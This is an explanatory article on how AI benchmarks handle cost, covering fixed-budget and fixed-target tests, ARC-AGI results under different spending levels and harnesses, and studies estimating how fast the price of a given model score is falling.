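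Token prices alone could explain why GPT-6 Astra cost nearly seven times as much as Sol, so the difference doesn't show that Sol used fewer tokens. Astra's tokens cost five times as much as Sol's at the ordinary rate. For cached text, Astra's price was $1 per million tokens, ten times Sol's if Sol kept its 95% discount. If both models had processed the same tokens, Astra would have cost between five and ten times as much, depending on how much of the text was cached.

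The tie in the index is also less precise than the difference in cost. Six of the nine benchmarks are small, with 40 problems in one and 66 to 132 tasks in each of the other five. If scores are around 50%, Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives the gap between two models' index scores a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, even excluding AA-Briefcase. Either model might really be ahead by 2 or 3 points. Plausible errors of this kind don't affect the sevenfold difference in cost, but they do affect which models are on the frontier, since a single point can add or remove a model.

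In November, most models on the cost frontier were from OpenAI, with some from Anthropic and Meta. When Artificial Analysis counted output tokens instead of dollars, the frontier had no Meta models, and its only model not from OpenAI was Claude Fable 5.2. As with HAL, a company can reach the cost frontier through low prices or the token frontier through short answers.

An average can also hide a loss in the skill a buyer needs. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index over GPT-6.1 Sol but lost 3 on the company's separate index of coding agents. Most of that loss came from a test of answering questions about code, where its score fell 14 points because it left out important facts more often. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol was already 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the coding index. Unless the index changed in between, a programmer who switched from Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol because the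 two tied overall would have given up about 5 points in coding for the lower price.

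## Fixing the budget or fixing the target

Many AI systems score higher when they can use more resources, such as money, memory or training text, so a comparison depends on how much evaluators let them use. A fixed-budget test gives every system the same limit on some resource and ranks them by score. A fixed-target test requires every system to reach the same score and ranks them by how little of the resource they use.

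Suppose system P scores 60% at $1 per task and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending. System Q scores 50% at $1 per task but gains 20 points with each tenfold increase.

| Spending per task | Score of P | Score of Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | 50% | 30% |
| $1 | 60% | 50% |
| $10 | 70% | 70% |
| $100 | 80% | 90% |

With a budget of $1, P wins by 10 points. With a target of 80%, Q wins because it needs about $32 per task, while P needs $100. The two curves cross at $10 and 70%. P wins at any budget or target below that point, and Q wins at any above it. Fixing the budget and fixing the target therefore produce different winners only when the organisers set the budget on one side of the crossing and the target on the other.

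The designs also fail in different circumstances. If P and Q both score 99% within the budget, a fixed-budget test can't separate them, but a fixed-target test can still compare what each spent to reach 95%. A fixed-target test gives no result for a system that never reaches the target. Where the curve is flat, it also turns a small chance error in the score into a large error in cost. If luck adds 2 points to P's measured scores, P appears to reach any target for 37% less money.

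Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose one budget or target. OpenAI did this for several benchmarks when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Anthropic's models reach similar maximum scores on most of the charts, but that OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. A test with a very large budget would therefore show a near tie, while a fixed-target test would show a clear win for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also warns that OpenAI selected the charts to look that way.

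### Limits on memory and training text

EfficientQA, a question-answering contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, fixed the budget in two tracks and the target in a third. The size of a system included its software, its model and any stored reference text. One track limited this to 6 gigabytes and another to 500 megabytes. In the third, the smallest system that answered at least 25% of the questions correctly won, and the winner was only about 30 megabytes. The 6-gigabyte limit was generous, since the best entry under it scored within about a point of the best unrestricted entry by automatic grading.

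BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits how much text entrants may use to train a language model. One track allows 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence, and another allows 10 million. The early rounds did not limit compute, and in 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher. From 2025 they allowed at most ten passes over the training text. Limiting one resource encourages entrants to use more of the others, so the organisers had to limit both text and compute to keep the contest about learning from little text.

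### The NLC2CMD energy prize

*NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in turning English requests into commands for Bash, a text-based way of controlling a computer. An entry might receive "copy a folder" and have to produce the right command and options. The contest set no energy budget, but it gave a prize to the most energy-efficient of the five most accurate entries. To be eligible, entrants had to reach a level of accuracy that depended on how well their rivals did.

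| Team | Accuracy score | Delay (seconds) | Energy per request (joules) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnum | 0.532 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Hubris | 0.513 | 14.87 | 12.04 |
| jb | 0.499 | 3.14 | 2.60 |
| AICore | 0.489 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| AINixCLAISimple | 0.429 | 0.01 | no reading |
| coinse-team | 0.163 | 0.45 | 343.58 |

The accuracy score runs from −1 to 1 and gives negative marks for choosing the wrong program. Among the teams with an energy reading, AICore would have won under a budget of 0.3 joules and Magnum under a budget of 0.5 joules. AINixCLAISimple had no reading because it used too little energy for the measuring tool to register. It searched a list of worked examples for the request most like the new one and returned the matching commands. A slightly better version, which the team failed to upload correctly, scored 0.472.

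The organisers at first measured power, which is energy per second, and Magnum found a way to exploit this. A program that uses 10 joules in one second draws 10 watts on average. If it pauses repeatedly and takes ten seconds, it averages only 1 watt, but it uses the same energy and keeps the user waiting. Agarwal and colleagues recommend measuring total energy instead. Dividing their reported energy by delay gives between 0.6 and 0.8 watts for the four most accurate teams but about 760 watts for coinse-team, so that team's energy figure is probably a measurement error.

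Participants also questioned whether the energy prize rewarded the right thing. A wrong command can delete a folder or start a long, useless computation. Saving a second of a person's time may also avoid more emissions than saving a second of computer time. A system that uses half a joule less per request but is slightly less accurate could easily waste more energy than it saves.

### Racing to a set quality

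MLPerf Training, a fixed-target test from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. In its main division everyone trains the same model, so the results compare chips and software rather than model designs. Training time alone also doesn't show the cost, which can be high even when the time is short. A system with 1,000 chips that finishes in 10 minutes uses 167 chip-hours, while one with 10 chips that takes 10 hours uses only 100.

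The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware as well as the target. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, falls to 3.28. They may change almost everything else, including the model's design. The 2024 baseline took 45 minutes, and by May 2025 the record was just under 3 minutes. Because the number of chips stayed the same, total chip time also fell by a factor of about fifteen.

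At least one method from the speedrun has helped at large scale. Muon is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and it became known through its speedrun records. The Chinese company Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, but had to add a safeguard because some of the model's internal values grew dangerously large in bigger runs.

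Muon's success doesn't show how often other winning methods would transfer. A three-minute race favours methods that learn quickly at the start, like P in the example. A large model may train for months, which could give a method like Q time to overtake P. Researchers can look for such a reversal by testing a method at several sizes, because a single record isn't enough to tell whether its advantage grows or shrinks.

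### OpenAI's o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

The ARC-AGI puzzles made the choice of budget hard to avoid. François Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every puzzle has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

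Language models did badly for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. The foundation, which runs the tests, then tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles that it keeps from the public. At OpenAI's direction it tested the model at two levels of spending:

| Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
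| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

A sample here is one attempt to reason through the puzzle. OpenAI did not explain how the system combined its samples, but systems of this kind usually choose an answer by vote or consensus. Each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the higher cost came entirely from taking more samples.

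The larger run used 171 times as many samples and scored 11.8 points higher, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At the prices in the table, the smaller run cost about $35 per correct answer, and each additional correct answer in the larger run cost about $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. The curve was also too flat for a precise fixed-target test, because a typical chance error on 100 tasks, 4 points, corresponds to more than two doublings of spending.

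The o3 preview's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% each describe the model at one budget, so neither is its single score. ARC Prize's public leaderboard already accepted only runs costing less than $10,000. The smaller run qualified and took first place, but the larger one, which costs $456,000 at the prices in the table, did not qualify. ARC Prize also announced that any reported result must now include efficiency, and chose cost as a first approximation of it.

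In June 2025 the foundation asked other evaluators to do the same. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* argues that developers can buy extra accuracy, and that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". Schwartz and colleagues made the same argument six years earlier in *Green AI*, but they were mostly concerned with spending on development. With o3, the finished model's score could vary by 12 points depending on how much the tester paid.

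o3 differed from earlier models in training as well as cost. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

### Two revisions of the price

ARC Prize has revised the cost of these runs twice without repeating the test. The preview had no public price, so in March 2025 the foundation used the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which works out at about $600 per million tokens. That put the smaller run at $200 per task. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the figure fell to $26.

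The run that scored 75.7% used 33.5 million tokens, and whether it met the leaderboard's cost limit depends on the price used. At $200 per task, the 100 tasks cost $20,000, twice the maximum. At $26 per task, they cost about $2,700.

ARC Prize appears not to have updated one figure on its page in the second revision. The foundation also ran the preview on 400 public puzzles, and the page gives the cost with 6 samples as $167 per task. That matches the o1-pro price, but at $80 per million tokens the cost would be about $22. The page therefore makes the public puzzles look six times as expensive to solve as the others, although they needed slightly fewer tokens.

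### ARC-AGI-1 for two cents a task

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, much cheaper and less accurate. ARC Prize's results from June 2025 show how the best choice changed with the budget:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $200 (at the o1-pro price) |
| o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
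| o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | $4.16 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 58.7% | $0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | 16.5% | $0.01 |

With a limit of 5 cents per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. With a limit of 50 cents, o3 scored highest, although o4-mini was only 2 points behind and cost a fifth less. Gemini was the cheapest model to reach 30%, o4-mini was the cheapest to reach 50%, and only the preview reached 70%. o3-pro was not the best choice at any of these budgets or targets, since it cost eight times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower.

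By then, ARC Prize had released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, on which the best of these systems scored 8.6%. It recommended the older set for comparing systems and measuring their efficiency, and the newer one for detecting breakthroughs. This advice is especially sensible for fixed-target tests, because none of these systems would have reached a target of even 10% on ARC-AGI-2.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 then rose again while the cost kept falling. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this Chinese model, dated July 31, 2026, scored 89.0% at 2 cents per task. The o3 preview had scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task, roughly 200,000 times as much. ARC Prize paid people $5 per task, 250 times the cost of DeepSeek's model, though the two human testers had scored 8 or 9 points higher on a similar set.

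Part of this fall may reflect practice on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues warn that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles used to test commercial models carry some risk of leaking, because evaluators have to send them to the developers' servers. They also argue that the reasoning models of 2025 did best on subjects their training data covered well, which makes a new kind of overfitting possible even when the test questions stay private. But memorised answers to ARC-AGI-1 cannot explain DeepSeek's score of 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task. A year earlier, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had cost $1.93 per task.

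### The Kaggle contests

ARC Prize also runs contests on Kaggle, with a much smaller budget than the public leaderboard. One version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Entries run offline, so they cannot call a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra.

The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. Commercial models could score higher that year, but they cost more. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro by itself scored 31% at 81 cents per task. A company called Poetiq then wrapped it in software that repeatedly checks and revises the answer, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task, about 38 times as much. Extra computation can also be wasted on an easy puzzle. On one from ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while the more intensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used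 138,000.

The Kaggle contest fixed both the budget and the target by offering a Grand Prize for reaching 85% within its limits. No team came close in 2025, but four reached the target a year later. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which fitted the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next into the budget. To run this 176-billion-parameter model on four modest L4 graphics chips, the system drops some of its specialised parts and stores most of the rest in three bits per number. Several copies of the model then write and test small programs to solve the puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard within the twelve-hour limit. Frieder attributes the result to many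 choices working together rather than to any single one.

The contest's budget covers only the final run, not what Qwen's developer spent on training or what entrants spent on adapting the model beforehand. The rise from 24% to 91% is therefore partly due to contestants having better open models to start from. Methods for small models probably improved too. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private puzzles.

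### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, measures efficiency in actions instead of money. It consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player sees the grid and the permitted actions but has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment.

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed on their first try. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a score of 100% as completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. If the median for a level was 40 actions, an AI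 that finished it in 80 would lose marks.

Each level is thus a small fixed-target test, with completion as the target and actions as the resource. ARC Prize chose actions because they show how much experience a player needs to learn a game, and compute doesn't show this. An AI could think for hours between moves without lowering its score. A low action count therefore doesn't mean a low cost, and ARC Prize reports cost separately.

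The foundation had expected AI to remain weak at action efficiency even after models could finish the games. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's more favourable setup, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, used 64.1% fewer on the 25 public games, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Beating the baseline by a wider margin cannot raise a score above 100%, so action counts may still distinguish models after their scores reach the maximum. However, the two averages may cover different games, so they don't show how much the newer model improved.

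### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 70.3% with another. The scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses, gave the model different kinds of memory.

In the Standard harness, the only reasoning a model keeps between moves is what it chooses to write in its notes. It may have to work out again what it understood two moves earlier, unless it wrote that down clearly. In the Provider Adapter harness, it can use the memory features that its developer built. For OpenAI's models, these preserve the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condense a long history.

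ARC Prize published the scores and total costs of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, in both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
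| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter was cheaper and more accurate at every setting. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time. The adapter's better memory improved accuracy while reducing cost, whereas the preview of o3 had gained accuracy at a higher cost.

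More reasoning also made most of these runs cheaper. With the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort, from no reasoning to the maximum. A model that reasons longer before each move probably needs fewer moves, and each move requires another paid call. The effort setting is therefore a poor substitute for a budget, and plotting scores against spending requires measuring the cost of each run.

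All twelve runs cost more than $10,000. A later version of the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has a note that it shows only systems below that limit, yet ARC Prize presents the best of these runs as record scores. In practice, ARC Prize has evidently stopped treating $10,000 as a firm maximum for ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI had pushed for this kind of setup before GPT-6 came out. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company ran its older GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories, and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding technology along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out developers' special settings to keep the comparison fair.

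Both have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. A customer who buys access to Astra can use OpenAI's memory features, so the adapter score is closer to what the customer gets. The Standard score measures how well a model does with the same minimal tools as its rivals. The choice of harness can also change which model leads. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

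Outside teams have produced even larger changes with their own software. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% without it. Some of that gain came from reruns. When a game scored below 80, the team ran it again at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

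ARC-AGI-3 also has a Kaggle contest, where entries run offline on a single graphics chip for at most nine hours. Tufa Labs won it in 2026 with 72.56%. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a nine-hour run would cost $18, about a thousandth of the cost of GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run. The teams built their software for these games, so the result shows what a specialised system can do on a small budget but doesn't show how Tufa's model compares with Astra.

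## The falling price of a given score

A benchmark that no longer ranks the best models can still measure progress. An evaluator picks a score that models have already reached, such as 75%, and tracks the lowest cost of reaching it with any available model. Suppose that over a year this cost falls tenfold, from 10 cents a question to 1 cent, while the best score on the leaderboard rises only from 97% to 98%. Most of that year's progress would show up in the cost.

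The price of a given score measures how cheaply developers can reproduce an existing ability, so it doesn't show whether the best models have gained new ones. The chosen score should be well below the ceiling, so that a few errors in the answer key don't determine which models reach it.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used this method for Epoch AI on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning effort and token budget. Since 2023 the price of a given score has fallen by an average of about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

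The rate of decline varies by subject. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts it at 7-fold to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline also slows over time, from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. The first model to reach a score may also be wasteful, because its developer was aiming for a record. Since the decline slows, the 13-fold average depends on how recently models first reached the scores in the sample.

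In the best-known example, a model that OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price. Roodman and Bye call the January model o3, but OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, and the January date matches a smaller model, o3-mini.

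At the average rate of 13-fold a year, a price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months, so the fall in this example is far steeper. One reason is probably that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% about three weeks after launch, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The example probably uses the new price, because $0.0004 would have bought at most 67 output tokens at the launch price, which leaves little room for reasoning, and now buys up to 333. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient serving systems, but also that the company was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

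An average rate also hides jumps. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), Epoch's price for FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Someone who measured it in early 2026 would have concluded that the price of difficult mathematics was hardly falling.

Roodman and Bye describe the fall in price as 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. Batteries took 33 years, from 1991 to 2024, to become 100 times cheaper. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given score falls 100-fold in about 1.8 years. But the comparison covers only AI's early commercial years, and TechSpot notes that Epoch had to extrapolate AI prices for the years before 2023.

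### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark from Epoch AI and multiplied it by the lowest price on archived pages from Artificial Analysis. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

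log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), and t is the date in years. The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main results cover only models on the Pareto frontier at the time.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all frontier models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, open-weight frontier models | Open-weight fall without hardware gains |
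| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

The last two columns show how Gundlach and colleagues separated better algorithms from other causes. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware, and shrinking profit margins should explain little of any fall in price. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year. Removing that effect from the 4.6-fold annual fall in price leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year (4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2). They attribute this remainder to algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, new model designs and distillation (training a small model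 on a larger one's output).

The 3-fold estimate is what remains after removing two known causes, so it includes the effect of any other causes, such as hosts accepting thinner margins. It also depends heavily on the choice of models. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the confidence interval includes no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers were aiming for speed or for skills the benchmark does not test. The effect of competition is even less certain. Dividing the fall for all frontier models by the fall for open ones puts it at 1.2-fold on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME.

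Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token for a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. For GPT-4's level on graduate science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their own figures are lower partly because they also count the number of tokens used, and reasoning models write many more of them.

They also found that prices fell faster at high scores. In the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits Epoch's finding that the fall slows with time, because models reached the highest scores most recently. The two studies can't show whether prices fall faster because a score is difficult or because it is new.

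Meanwhile, the price of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but the next gain in accuracy takes 100 times as much inference, a record score costs ten times as much as before. Higher spending also accounted for some of the rise in scores. Among frontier models, holding price constant reduced the yearly improvement on the logit scale from 1.30 to 0.68 on GPQA Diamond and from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME.

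Epoch AI argues that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability soon falls. This helps buyers whose needs stay the same, but not those who always want the best model, because they move to a new, expensive one before the old one gets cheaper.

### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices across the market instead of following the cheapest model. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, and the main results cover January 2025 to July 2026. In that period, the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Buyers gained mainly from better new models at similar prices, and an index that tracks each model separately does not measure that gain.

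Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, then used a regression to estimate how the price per token changed for a constant level of capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used the method for computers. Zhu's index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%.

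An earlier version of the paper, from August 2026, gave a fall of 0.73, or roughly a halving each year. Zhu later found that much of the drop in the final month came from a change in the source of the prices, and left that month out. In the revision, Zhu also withdrew the result that the price per completed task seemed to have stopped falling. Zhu had measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, and had applied that measurement to all the earlier months, so the price per task could have been rising or falling.

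The price per token fell in steps. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index showed no clear change between January and July 2026. Luna's price cut came at the very end of July, probably too late to affect the result.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into market tiers and found rates similar to Zhu's. Prices per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which are declines of 47% and 36% a year. These tiers do not hold capability constant, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

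### How a 13-fold fall and a 40% fall can both be right

Suppose that in the first year only one model scores 75% on a test. It costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens per question. In the second year it is still on sale at the same price. A new small model also scores 75%, costs $2 per million tokens and uses 4,000 tokens per question. A new large model scores 90%, costs $12 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens per question.

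| What one follows | First year | Second year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest way to score 75%, per question | 10 cents | 0.8 cents | 12.5-fold fall |
| Cheapest model that scores 75%, per million tokens | $10 | $2 | 5-fold fall |
| Average model that scores 75%, per million tokens | $10 | $4.47 | 55% fall |
| The original model, per million tokens | $10 | $10 | No change |
| The best model, per question | 10 cents | 24 cents | 2.4-fold rise |

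The average here is a geometric mean, which price indexes commonly use. All five rows describe the same market. The first row resembles Epoch's estimate, the third resembles Zhu's index, and the last resembles the rising cost of record scores in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

In the example, tracking the cheapest model instead of the average one turns a 55% fall into a 5-fold fall. The effect is smaller in Zhu's data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year, slightly less than the whole index did. Among models above the top quartile, it fell by 57%, or 2.3-fold. Choosing the cheapest capable model therefore explains some of the gap between Zhu and Epoch, but a factor of five or six remains unexplained.

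Some of the rest may come from token use, since a newer model on a low reasoning setting can often reach an old score with a much shorter answer, and Epoch looks for such settings. We can't test this with Zhu's data, because the figures for price per task cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Epoch's series also starts in 2023, while Zhu's starts in 2025 and includes seven months without a clear fall.

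How much buyers save also depends on what they buy. A company that asks the same kind of question every year can keep the whole saving, but many buyers spend it on better models. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Yet a price index for the whole market can still fall quickly. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu's method gives a 7-fold fall when all models are weighted equally and a 21-fold fall when they are weighted by the tokens people bought. The sample is small and the uncertainty wide, but buyers in it seem to have favoured the models that offered the most for their price.

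The two estimates are therefore compatible, although no study has measured how much each difference in method contributes to the gap between them. Epoch's figure is the better guide for a buyer who has a fixed task and is willing to switch models, while Zhu's is more useful for a statistician adjusting national accounts for inflation.

### Subsidies and tuned models

Investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Nils H. Lehr raised this objection in a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye. A constant subsidy would lower every price without changing the rate at which prices fall, so only a growing subsidy could exaggerate that rate. For prices to fall 13-fold a year for three years while costs fell 5-fold a year, companies would have to go from charging the full cost to charging about 6% of it. The prices of open-weight models, which many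 firms compete to host, also fell nearly 5-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' main results. Subsidies may therefore exaggerate the fall, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

The price of a given score can fall much faster than the cost of finished work, which also includes retries, checks and human approval. If a model's answer costs $1 and a person's check costs $5, a 13-fold fall in the model's price lowers the total by only 15%, from $6 to $5.08.

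A cheap model may match an older model's score without matching its ability if its developer tuned it to the test. In 2024, the investment firm a16z found that the price of a given MMLU score had been falling by a factor of ten each year, but it acknowledged that developers can easily train models on MMLU, deliberately or not.

A newer or private test can reveal whether this has happened. DeepSeek's model that solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 2 cents each also did well on the harder second set. The price of a given score on FrontierMath, whose problems are nearly all private, has also fallen sharply. OpenAI claims more broadly that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier for 6% of their cost per task. That would be a 17-fold fall, close to Epoch's average, but the figure comes from the company selling the model.

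### When contamination changes the price index

Zhu tested how much suspect benchmarks affect the index. The capability scale relies on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into training data, newer models should do better on it than their results on other benchmarks would predict. Zhu could check nine of the ten for this pattern and found it in six. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between newer and older models, such as their training in step-by-step reasoning.

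Zhu then removed the six benchmarks and recalculated everything. The ranking of models barely changed (the correlation with the old ranking was 0.998), but the price index changed much more. The table shows the index's yearly fall under three ways of handling the uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of capability estimates | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
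| Random draws from each model's plausible range (main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Correction toward the average for similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken at face value | 59% | 32% |

A price index depends on how much more buyers pay for each unit of capability, not only on how the models rank. Capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the period, with or without the six suspect benchmarks. If the estimates are taken at face value, one standard deviation of capability was associated with a difference in log price of 1.00 with all ten benchmarks and 0.48 without the six. Without them, the same rise in capability was therefore worth about half as much in log terms, so the quality-adjusted price fell more slowly.

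Once the suspect benchmarks are removed, all three methods estimate a price fall of about 30%, but the true figure may be different. Only the face-value estimate is then statistically distinguishable from no fall, and with the main method, even the difference between the estimates with and without those benchmarks could be due to chance. Still, a benchmark can be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to measure how fast they are getting cheaper.

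### Training compute for a given capability

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability is also falling. Estimates of the decline range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a decline of about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The paper covered only the main training run on general text, not the later stages that have since added much of models' ability to reason.

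In their paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues later estimated about 6-fold a year, using this relation:

C = k · log₁₀(F) + b

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of the methods and data behind it. The factor k is the gain in capability from ten times as much compute. Suppose better methods raise capability by 2 points a year at constant compute. If k is 2, each year's improvement is equivalent to 10 times the compute, but if k is 4, it is equivalent to only 3.2 times. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues had only twelve, all from Meta's Llama family.

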